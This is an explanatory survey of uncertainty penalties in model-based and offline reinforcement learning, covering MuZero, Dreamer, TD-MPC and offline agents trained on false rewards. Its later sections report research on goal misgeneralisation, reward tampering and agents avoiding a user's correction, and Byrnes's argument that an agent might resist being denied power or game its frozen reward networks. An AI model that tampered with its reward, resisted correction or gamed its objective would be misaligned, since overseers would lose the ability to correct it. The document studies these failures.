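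The discount appears squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. The variance of each reward comes from uncertainty about the reward of a given state and uncertainty about which state the agent will reach. The method calculates the effect of state uncertainty using the slope of the reward head, which measures how much the predicted reward changes when the latent state changes slightly. An extra head, trained by bootstrapping like the value head, estimates the uncertainty of the value at the end of the path.

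Suppose two predicted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the value at the end has a standard deviation of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and independent errors, the variance at the root is $1 + 0.81 \times 4 + 0.6561 \times 100 \approx 69.9$, which is a standard deviation of 8.4. If a shared flaw made all three predictions too high together, the standard deviations would add up to $1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 10 = 10.9$. The formula can therefore understate the uncertainty when the reward and value heads share most of a network, as they often do.

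Oren and colleagues add the standard deviation to an action's score to encourage exploration. They suggest a conservative version that would discourage uncertain actions in offline learning, but they leave it to future work.

Deep Sea is a grid puzzle in which only one sequence of actions leads to the goal. An agent with the bonus and a MuZero-style model found the goal in all 23 training runs. An agent with MuZero's usual random exploration never found it in 20 runs.

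Oren and colleagues gave the agent with the MuZero-style model counts of how often it had visited each true state, which a real agent wouldn't have. They did this because they didn't trust novelty estimates based on MuZero's latent states. When rewards are rare, MuZero's training may map every situation to nearly the same latent state, so none looks new.

A more realistic solution is to train the model to reconstruct the true state, which forces it to keep different situations apart. Novelty can then be estimated with *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. A large copying error means that an input is probably new. This version found the goal in 19 of 20 runs. However, reconstructing the state gives up one of MuZero's main advantages, that the model need not represent anything irrelevant to reward, value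 or policy.

### Penalising predicted rewards during the search

*Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, is the most direct test of pessimism in a MuZero-like search. The agent learned from 5 million recorded frames of a simplified Breakout. Each of five networks followed an action sequence through its own latent states and predicted the rewards. The search used the average of the five predictions minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

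| Method | Mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.28 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble penalty | 10.59 | 1.58 |
| Only recorded state-action pairs | 9.89 | 0.57 |
| Dropout penalty | 5.61 | 0.34 |

The ensemble improved the score only after van Wolfswinkel added the penalty, so the gain didn't come from having five networks alone. The best penalty weight was 0.5, and too large a weight reduced the score to zero. In the dropout method, one network makes ten predictions, each with different randomly chosen units switched off. The spread of these predictions didn't help in choosing actions.

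Limiting the search to recorded state-action pairs also worked, but the agent used the real simulator to identify the states it would reach. An offline agent has no such simulator, so 9.89 is an upper bound for this method. Softer penalties based on the number of recorded visits did not improve the results.

The thesis used one game and three training runs per method, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The agent had no value head and planned at most 32 steps ahead. With its discount of 0.97, about 38 per cent of the total discount weight falls after step 32. The experiment therefore supports penalising predicted rewards within a search, but it doesn't show how the penalty would interact with a learned value head.

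### Pessimism when the agent recomputes its targets

Even an agent that keeps acting in the environment can learn from actions it never takes. *Efficient TDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an agent that builds on BMPC. The agent, EfficientTDMPC, scores whole action sequences, as TD-MPC2 does, instead of using a tree search. As in MuZero, the reward and value heads learn to make correct predictions from the latent states the model generates.

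BMPC trains its actor to copy the planner. The planner's old choices go out of date, so BMPC plans again from stored states, much like Reanalyse. The actor learns from the new plans, but the agent doesn't carry them out in the environment. If a plan exploits an error in the model or the value head, the actor copies the mistake and no new observation corrects the plan.

Evers and colleagues make the planner pessimistic only when it recomputes these targets. Their agent has four transition models and two value heads, which give eight estimates of each plan's return. The planner maximises

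$$\hat Q - \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{std}(\text{eight estimates})}{\sqrt{8}}$$

where $\hat Q$ is the mean estimate and $\beta = 10$. The penalty is therefore about 3.5 times the standard deviation. Suppose one plan has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 4, while another has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 1. Their penalised scores are 85.9 and 91.5, so the actor learns from the second plan. The division by $\sqrt 8$ would be right for independent estimates. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that theirs aren't independent, because several of them share a model or a value head, but they found no problem in practice.

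When the agent acts, the planner applies no penalty, so the agent can still try uncertain plans and learn from the results. The value head learns the ordinary return, without penalties, of an actor that has become more cautious, whereas in Dreamer with a reward penalty, the value includes the expected future penalties.

Like DreamerV3-XP, EfficientTDMPC has only one reward head, so its penalty can miss that head's mistakes.

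Evers and colleagues compared $\beta = 10$ with $\beta = 0$ on eight control tasks, with eight training runs each. The penalty helped on tasks in which an episode can end early, such as humanoid walking, where the agent may fall. It didn't help on tasks with a fixed length, and they report that it can do harm. One plausible reason is that an agent that falls loses all its later rewards, so it loses more by following an overrated plan when the episode can end early.

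On the humanoid walking task, a penalty weight of $\beta = 10$ gave the best result among 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30. Even $\beta = 30$ was better than no penalty, so a wide range of weights worked on that task. The researchers use the penalty only on tasks that can end early, and they haven't yet tested this rule on other benchmarks.

Much of EfficientTDMPC's improvement came from averaging rather than pessimism. Averaging makes it harder for a plan to score well because of an error in a single model. Giving BMPC four transition models and averaging their estimates raised its performance over the course of training by 22 per cent on five tasks, and using eight models raised it by 33 per cent. While acting, EfficientTDMPC also averages return estimates from rollouts of one to six steps, much as Filos and colleagues do. Together with some practical changes, but without the penalty, these changes raised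 performance on the five tasks by 56 per cent over BMPC.

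## What does a pessimistic agent do when its reward labels are wrong?

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents on rewards that were unrelated to the task or the exact opposite of the true ones, and many of the agents still did the task well. This is surprising because an uncertainty penalty lowers predictions that have little data behind them but doesn't correct errors in the recorded rewards, so a pessimistic agent with the wrong rewards might be expected to pursue the wrong goal more cautiously.

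### Training on false rewards

The researchers kept the states and actions of standard datasets but changed the rewards, setting them all to 0, drawing each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversing their signs. Zero and random rewards carry no information about the task, while negated rewards favour doing it badly.

The experiments compared five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets from HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the one-legged robot Hopper, and on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and IQL (implicit Q-learning) are popular in practice, and the Decision Transformer chooses actions to match a requested return and has no explicit pessimism. None of the five learns a world model. The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC. The "imitation" policy copies the recorded actions.

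| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
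| Walker2d, medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 108.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | — | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | — | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | — | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Hopper's true reward is 1 per step for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque. The episode ends if the robot falls. On the medium dataset, an agent trained on the negative of this reward still scored 91.5. An agent trained with zero rewards kept the robot upright for almost all of an episode's 1,000 steps, compared with 457 steps in the data and 808 for the agent trained on the true reward.

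The false rewards lowered scores substantially on other datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, which mixes mediocre and good running, all three cut the score to about half of the true-reward score or slightly less, well below the score from imitation. On HalfCheetah mixed, IQL scored 43.7 with the true reward and 18.1 with the negated one, while imitation scored 35.9.

Some of these comparisons change the data as well as the rewards. In the Hopper and Walker2d runs with false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the robot falls, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling. Removing these steps accounts for most of the change in at least two scores. On the random Hopper dataset, it raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, compared with 22.6 for zero rewards on the same edited data. On Walker2d medium, it lowered CQL's score with the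 true reward from 81.4 to 2.1, compared with 2.0 for zero rewards.

The true reward also had some influence on the runs with false rewards. For each dataset and type of reward, the researchers tried up to four pessimism settings and kept the one with the best true score. An engineer with only the false rewards couldn't have chosen the setting this way.

In Meta-World, ATAC inserted a peg in 82 per cent of trials with the true reward and 92 per cent with the negated one, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. On a drawer-opening task, zero rewards reduced ATAC's success rate from 72 to 35 per cent, while imitation reached 88 per cent. Li and colleagues modified Meta-World so that an episode ends when the arm succeeds and the data mark the success as permanent. They note that the original version, in which every episode lasts 500 steps, generally wouldn't help the agents in the same way.

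### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world where an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The dataset has 500 episodes of up to 20 steps. In 100 of them, the agent takes the best path to the key and stays there until the episode ends. In the other 400, it walks into lava, which ends the recording.

An imitation policy copies the most common path and ends up in the lava, for a return of −1.19. The researchers compared it with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), whose update *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

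$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat P\hat V(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

PEVI has a simple world model made of tables, in which $\hat r$ estimates the reward and $\hat P$ estimates the transitions. In the grid world, the uncertainty penalty $\Gamma$ is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records of that state and action. A pair with no records gets a very low value, $V_{\min}$. PEVI reached the key and earned the best possible return, 0.92, with the true rewards and with all three kinds of false reward.

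Suppose the labels are negated, so that the reward is 1 for lava and −1 for the key, and ignore the small rewards for other steps. The data contain no steps after the agent enters the lava, so the agent adds $V_{\min}$ to the reward there. With $V_{\min} = -10$, the lava path has a value of $1 - 10 = -9$ and the key path has a value of −1, so the agent goes to the key. With $V_{\min} = -1$, the lava path would have a value of 0 and the agent would take it. The pessimism has to be strong enough to outweigh any advantage the false labels create.

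Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay where the data continue a *survival instinct*. Imitation lacks it because the incentive concerns the long run. The imitation policy takes only actions recorded in the data, but those actions lead it to a place where the data end.

In general terms, let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if a state-action pair lies outside the data support and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{\text{data}}(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the recorded rewards, whether or not they are right, and $J_c(\pi)$ the discounted sum of $c$. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves

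$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{data}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0$$

Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint requires the policy to stay within the data. The agent still maximises the recorded reward, but only among policies that obey this constraint.

The proof applies to every reward function that matches the labels on the data and takes values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. Under each of them, a pessimistic agent does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. If $R$ is large enough, one of these functions is the recorded reward minus a heavy penalty for leaving the data. In an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between −1 and 1, leaving the data can gain the agent at most $2H$, so a penalty of $2H+1$ outweighs any gain.

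On the mixed Hopper dataset with negated rewards, PSPI kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0, with no measurable variation between runs. A hopper that stands still for a whole episode scores about 31 because it collects only the reward for staying upright. PSPI had probably learned to stand still, which earns close to the lowest true reward a hopper can get without falling.

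### Positive data bias

The survival instinct helps only if the policies that stay within the data are good. Li and colleagues say a dataset has a *positive bias* for a set of possible reward labels if this holds whichever labels from the set the agent receives. More exactly, the bias is $1/\varepsilon$ if every policy that solves the constrained problem has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and policies that nearly solve it do only slightly worse. The bias is infinite if $\varepsilon = 0$.

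Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because an agent can stay within the data only by acting optimally. This explains why ATAC did so well on the expert datasets. Poor behaviour can also produce a positive bias if recording stops whenever something goes wrong, so that long episodes tend to be good ones. In the grid world, for example, 80 per cent of the episodes ended in lava. An expert who very occasionally makes a terrible mistake, however, may produce data without a positive bias, because the data's support then includes the mistake. An imitation policy would rarely repeat it, but a pessimistic agent with false rewards might repeat it whenever it could.

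The main theorem combines the two ideas and assumes that the recorded rewards are bounded, that the data cover everything the best policy does, and that the agent is pessimistic enough. With high probability, the learned policy is then unlikely to leave the data, and its true return falls short of the best policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ plus a small term that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the labels are correct or the data have a positive bias. The theory leaves out the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

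More varied data can weaken this protection. With the true reward, ATAC scored higher on the mixed Hopper dataset than on the medium one, 101.5 against 84.8. With negated rewards, it scored lower on the mixed dataset, 48.1 against 91.5. The mixed data come from many policies and so contain more ways to stay upright, some better than others, and the agent needs a correct reward to pick the better ones. Engineers usually try to collect data that are as varied as possible, but this is a good idea only if they trust their reward labels.

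### Using false rewards as a test

If an agent does well with zero rewards, its score with the true reward is poor evidence that it learned anything from that reward. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the Decision Transformer scored between 78 and 82 with all four kinds of label. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training with false rewards as well as the true one when comparing algorithms. They also estimate a dataset's positive bias by dividing the best achievable score by how far the worst run with false rewards falls below it. Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give $100/8.5 \approx 12$ for Hopper medium and $100/59 \approx 1.7$ for HalfCheetah medium-expert. The estimate requires the true scores of the trained policies, so a designer who has only doubtful labels can't calculate it.

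Other researchers use similar tests. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three false rewards to screen datasets for experiments on learning rewards from people's preferences. If agents do well with false rewards, the dataset is unsuitable, because even a useless reward model would look good on it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports results with true and with zero rewards for every task, and warns that the reward has little effect on agents trained only on expert demonstrations. The labels did matter on most of its tasks, where zero rewards gave roughly the lowest score and true rewards the highest.

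*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) tested zero-reward labels on a simulated car that has to brake for pedestrians. The labels hurt IQL and CQL considerably more than BPPO. The paper suggests that IQL and CQL spread label errors through bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can't be the complete explanation, since ATAC and PSPI also bootstrap and often did well in the earlier study. The comparison is also based on training curves, and the paper cautions that stable training doesn't guarantee better performance.

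### MOPO and MOReL with a learned reward

Li and colleagues also analyse variants of MOPO and MOReL that learn the reward. Their version of MOReL considers every world model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. A state-action pair counts as known only if any two of these models, with rewards $r_1, r_2$ and transitions $T_1, T_2$, satisfy

$$|r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)| + \gamma V_{\max}\, D\big(T_1(s,a),T_2(s,a)\big) \le \xi$$

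where $D$ is the total variation distance and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. Any other pair receives a large negative reward and leads to the absorbing state. This also closes the gap in MOReL's original definition, which left the ordinary reward in place at the unknown pair itself.

With $\xi$ below 1, no pair outside the data can count as known. For any model that fits the data, we can change the predicted reward at such a pair to 1 or −1, whichever has the opposite sign. The changed model fits equally well, but the two predictions differ by at least 1. The variant therefore has a survival instinct. The bound on its shortfall under the recorded rewards shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

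Li and colleagues state a similar result for MOPO, provided that the penalty outside the data is on the scale of the largest possible return. They omit the proof. Both results assume finitely many states and actions.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real ensembles, which contain a handful of networks rather than every model that fits the data. If every recorded reward is zero, all the networks will probably predict zero everywhere, including far from the data. Disagreement about the reward then gives the agent no reason to stay within the data, so any survival instinct has to come from the transition penalty. MOPO's agent would in effect be minimising its transition uncertainty, which could mean repeating the behaviour in the data or standing still. CROP would have a similar problem because it limits its reward head to the range of the recorded rewards. If those are all zero,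 the head can only predict zero and can't lower the reward of rare actions.

Li and colleagues leave experiments with model-based agents to future work. Their D4RL and Meta-World results all come from agents without a world model, so for MOPO and MOReL the argument is only theoretical.

### Unseen rewards and wrong labels

The argument about MOReL works because a model can fit the data and still predict anything at a state-action pair that isn't in the data. If a pair is in the data with a false label, every model that fits the data must predict roughly that label, so the models agree and the pair counts as known.

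Suppose an agent subtracts $10/\sqrt n$ from the average recorded reward of each action:

| Action | Records | Recorded reward | Penalised reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| B | 10,000 | 8 | 7.9 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The penalty steers the agent away from C, whose reward is uncertain, but hardly affects B, whose label is wrong. The agent therefore picks B and earns nothing. More records of B with the same false label would shrink B's penalty further. B resembles the worthless plan that five reward heads all scored at 7, except that here the error comes from the labels rather than from how the heads extrapolate.

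The formal guarantees also depend on the reward labels. For a single choice among several options, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that the pessimistic choice falls short of the best option by no more than the uncertainty about the best option's reward. This bound assumes that the recorded rewards are samples of the true reward. If they aren't, the bound applies to the recorded reward instead.

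PEVI's negated labels in the grid world were as wrong as B's, and PEVI had hundreds of records to support them. It avoided the lava only because the recordings ended there. If they had continued for the full 20 steps, the lava would have been an ordinary part of the data, and PEVI would have gone there to collect the false reward. The survival instinct leaves wrong labels uncorrected, but it helps when the data happen to exclude the behaviour those labels favour.

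### When the data have the opposite bias

The same pressure to stay within the data can make an agent learn the wrong behavior even when its reward is correct. Suppose an agent learns to treat patients from hospital records that stop when a patient recovers and goes home. The labels correctly give 1 for recovery and 0 for every other step. If the agent assigns a value of −10 to whatever follows the last record, recovery is worth $1 - 10 = -9$, while keeping the patient ill in hospital is worth about 0, so the agent learns to avoid curing people. The theorem doesn't apply here because the data don't cover what happens after the best treatment succeeds. Marking recovery as a permanent success, as Li and colleagues did in Meta-World, would fix the problem, but only if the designer notices it.

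Behaviour missing from the data is harder to fix. If the doctors in the records never offered a treatment to one group of patients, a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't offer it either, however high the reward for those patients' recovery. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce such social biases and that relabelling the data with a different reward doesn't easily correct them, but they did not test this experimentally.

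They tested whether editing the data can make an agent safer. They removed every step with a safety cost from 16 datasets of simulated robots, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data with the ordinary rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, which was also given the unsafe data and the limit, did so on 7. But on four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit. The specialised methods mostly exceeded the limit on these tasks too, though by less.

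## Does the reward head decide what the trained agent does?

The hopper trained on negated rewards still stayed upright, so recorded rewards do not always determine what an agent learns. After training, the reward head no longer influences Dreamer's actor or the policies that MOPO and MOReL produce.

PlaNet, an early relative of Dreamer, still uses its reward head to choose actions after training. Before each move, it searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward and carries out the first action. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes DreamerV2 as a successor that replaces this search with a value head and an actor, both trained on the world model's predictions.

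MuZero lies in between, because its search combines the reward and value heads with a policy prior. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) compared versions of MuZero that used search at different stages. Search at evaluation time helped only slightly in most environments, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a pendulum task. In Breakout, He and colleagues found that more simulations with the learned model improved play, but never beyond what the policy prior achieved alone.

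A trained MuZero may therefore do nearly as well on many tasks without its reward head. A faulty head can still do harm, because wrong predictions can make the search override the prior, even on tasks where searching with correct predictions adds little.

### Optimising a policy at deployment

An agent with a trained actor can also start using a reward head at deployment. Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, begin with ReBRAC, an offline method without a world model that keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour. They then fit a transition model and a reward head to the same dataset. In each real state, the policy acts in many imagined rollouts of $H$ steps, and the method estimates

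$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r(s_j,a_j) + \gamma^H Q\big(s_H,\pi_\psi(s_H)\big)\Big]$$

where $\psi$ stands for the policy's weights and $Q$ is ReBRAC's critic. The method changes the weights slightly to raise $J$, takes the action that the updated policy chooses, and repeats the procedure in the next state. Unlike PlaNet, it doesn't score separate action sequences, and the policy keeps changing throughout deployment.

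On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, this raised the average score from 93.9 to 98.5 and improved the score on every dataset. On six maze datasets, the average rose from about 78 to 85, though scores on the hardest mazes varied widely between training runs. Deb and colleagues also report an average of 94.4 on nine locomotion datasets where MOReL scored 72.9 and MOPO 42.1. But the starting policy, trained with ReBRAC, already averages 88.6 on those nine, which accounts for most of the lead.

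The procedure increases the time needed to pick an action on Hopper from about 0.4 milliseconds for the original policy to nearly 200 for the optimised one. A faster version, which generates each imagined state in a single pass through the network, still raised the locomotion average from 94.9 to 97.9.

Rollouts of 5 or 10 steps with one weight update per action gave most of the benefit. With rollouts this short, the objective depends mostly on the critic. The objective has no uncertainty penalty, although a designer could subtract one from each predicted reward. Larger or more frequent updates helped further on Walker2d, but on Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, they could amplify errors in the model and the critic. Optimising at deployment therefore brings back the risk of model exploitation.

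### An unfamiliar state

Suppose a delivery robot that learned from data collected on dry floors comes to a wet corridor. It can cross or take a detour. Its planner uses an ensemble of world models, which predicts an average return of 10 for crossing and 8 for the detour, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the scores are 6 and 7.5, and the robot takes the detour.

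Now suppose the robot has only an actor, trained under the same penalty. The actor learned to avoid uncertain steps in its imagined rollouts, but none of those rollouts contained a wet floor. In the wet corridor, its network turns the camera image into an action, perhaps the same one as in a dry corridor, and nothing computes the ensemble's disagreement. The penalty shaped the actor's weights only during training, so the robot may avoid the dangers that appeared in its imagined rollouts but not others.

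A designer can add the missing check by running the ensemble alongside the actor and stopping the robot when the ensemble's members disagree by more than a threshold. This detects the problem but doesn't find a better action, so the robot needs a safe fallback. Stopping to wait for help works for a delivery robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

The planner's check can fail too. Models trained only on dry floors may all confidently predict a safe crossing. If the detour is also wet, the penalties may be too similar to help the planner choose. A planner that looks five steps ahead may detect the danger too late to avoid it, whereas an actor trained under a penalty may have learned to stay away from such places.

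Penalties at decision time had mixed results in experiments by van Wolfswinkel and by Spieler and Behnke. Neither experiment changed the environment between training and testing, so they don't show how a planner would handle the wet corridor.

### Policies that pursue something else

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

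The reward was correct throughout, but the training levels never distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then faced levels with twice as many keys as chests. There it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

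*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that misses the moved coin because it can't reach it would not count.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic separately. On 950 images from the game, the critic's value was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned the wrong objective too, but its objective differed from the actor's. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. The agent instead went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it.

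Predictions of this agent's behaviour based on the critic's values would have been wrong. In the edge-of-reach failure, by contrast, the actor follows a mistaken value head. The permeable wall is the more worrying result for a designer who wants to make an agent cautious through its value head, because a penalty in the value head affects behaviour only if the actor learns to follow it in new situations.

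The agents in these experiments used PPO, a standard method that trains an actor and a critic on real experience, and had no world model or reward head. Dreamer's actor also learns from a critic's estimates, so it could diverge in the same way, but the experiments don't show that it does.

A planner with a learned reward head wouldn't necessarily do better. In the training levels the coin is always next to the wall, so the head could learn to predict a reward of 10 for reaching the wall. An ensemble of heads would reveal the ambiguity only if some learned to recognise the coin and others the wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, deliberately learns several reward hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using feedback from a language model instead.

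Better planning can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's reward model has a systematic bias, a more accurate transition model lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. In CoinRun, for example, a planner that predicts the enemies well will reach the wall every time, while one that mispredicts them may die on the way.

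### Planning with the current reward function

One safety argument for using an explicit reward at decision time concerns *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also change either number itself by stepping on a special tile.

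Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3 per step. The remedy is to judge future states by the reward function in force when the agent makes its plan. Let $\Theta_t$ be the setting of the reward function at step $t$. An agent planning at step $k$ then maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

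By the initial numbers, tampering and collecting everything is worth $2 - 1 = 1$ per step, while collecting only the rocks is worth 2, so tampering is no longer the better choice.

The agent may still resist correction. If it foresees that a corrected reward function would make it gather diamonds later, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as if the current function would govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The argument assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world and that the reward for a state doesn't depend on later changes to the function.

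Model-based agents seem well suited to this design, because they can simulate future states and score them with a function the designer chooses. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this an "elegant solution". However, the reward heads in Dreamer and MuZero learn to predict the reward that the agent will *receive*, which may differ from what the designer's chosen function would give. If the agent has ever stepped on a tile and received more reward, the head can learn to predict high rewards after tampering, and a planner that uses it will move toward the tiles. A head trained and frozen before any tampering would be closer to the proposal, but its predictions for tampered states would be extrapolations.

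Everitt and colleagues also limit their claims to the objective the agent optimises. They leave open how to specify a good reward function and whether a trained network will pursue the objective it was trained on. The second question matters little for a planner that computes the sum above before each action, but the CoinRun results are a reason to doubt that an actor trained on that sum will pursue it.

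### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture in which the objective is a separate part of the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a *cost module* that outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort. The agent's designers permanently fix one part of the module, the *intrinsic cost*, which measures immediate discomfort. The other part is a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun (2022) shows the critic learning from stored states and the costs that followed them. Apart from the sign, the intrinsic cost corresponds to a reward head and the critic to a value head, but training can't alter the intrinsic cost.

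The agent can plan by searching for actions with a low predicted cost, so it uses its objective when choosing what to do. It also has a reactive mode, described in lecture slides from Temple University, where the actor computes an action directly. In that mode, the fixed cost affects behaviour only through what the actor has already learned, as the reward head does in Dreamer.

LeCun argues that such an architecture would be controllable. Steven Byrnes disagrees in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), and his objection applies even when the agent plans with its cost module at every step. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that a capable agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from withholding power. Leaving out these three drives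 wouldn't be enough, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interference.

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as pleasure at human joy, but doesn't specify how to compute them. Byrnes imagines developers training a network on people's ratings of video frames for joy, praise and pain, then freezing it. The network might give an excellent score to people on a permanent heroin drip who keep thanking the AI. The agent might also discover that films with odd textures get undeservedly high scores, and make such films to watch. Freezing the network prevents the agent from altering it but also leaves its errors in place. The critic has a similar weakness, because a search through very unusual plans tends to find the ones it overrates.

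As with an ensemble of reward heads, a penalty for disagreement among several rating networks wouldn't catch films that fool all of them.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply about LeCun's proposed world model, suggests changes to the architecture. To address plans that exploit the critic, it recommends judging them by explicit scientific theories instead of intuitive guesses, and continuously working to keep people and AI systems in agreement about those theories. It says these measures respond to the problem but don't solve it, and adds that human developers also fall for plans that merely look clever.

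Byrnes anticipates a different reply, that a paper sketching a vision can leave the details for later. He answers that making a powerful AI care about people is too important to count as a detail. He grants that it must be possible in principle, because most humans have drives that make them care about other people. His examples are thought experiments about agents far more capable than Dreamer or MuZero, so they show how the design could fail but not how likely that is.

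Fixing only the cost raises a further difficulty because, in the passages Byrnes quotes, the intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module or the world model, both of which keep learning. Everitt and colleagues show why this matters for any reward based on an agent's internal beliefs. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed function of these numbers would reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. To preserve the objective, the designers would have to freeze the representation too, or update the function to match it.

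### Altering the reward head

A designer can measure how much a reward head matters by changing it and watching what the agent does. Suppose goal A gives a reward of 10, goal B gives 0, and each is 20 steps from the start, in opposite directions. The designer swaps the two predicted rewards without changing the transition model, then tests the agent three times: immediately, after retraining only the value head, and after retraining the actor too.

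Dreamer's actor will still walk to A in the first two tests. A planner that looks five steps ahead will also walk to A in the first test, even though it uses the new rewards. No five-step plan from the start reaches either goal, so the old value head decides. In the second test the planner should switch to B. One way to score the change is

$$\text{response} = \frac{J_{\text{new}}(\pi') - J_{\text{new}}(\pi)}{J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{fresh}}) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi)}$$

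where $J_{\text{new}}$ is the return under the swapped rewards, $\pi$ is the original behaviour, $\pi'$ is the behaviour after the change, and $\pi_{\text{fresh}}$ is that of an agent trained on the new rewards from scratch. If the original agent earns 0, the fresh one 10 and the altered one 9, the response is 0.9. The test should include unfamiliar starting states, because the CoinRun agent looked faultless until the coin moved.

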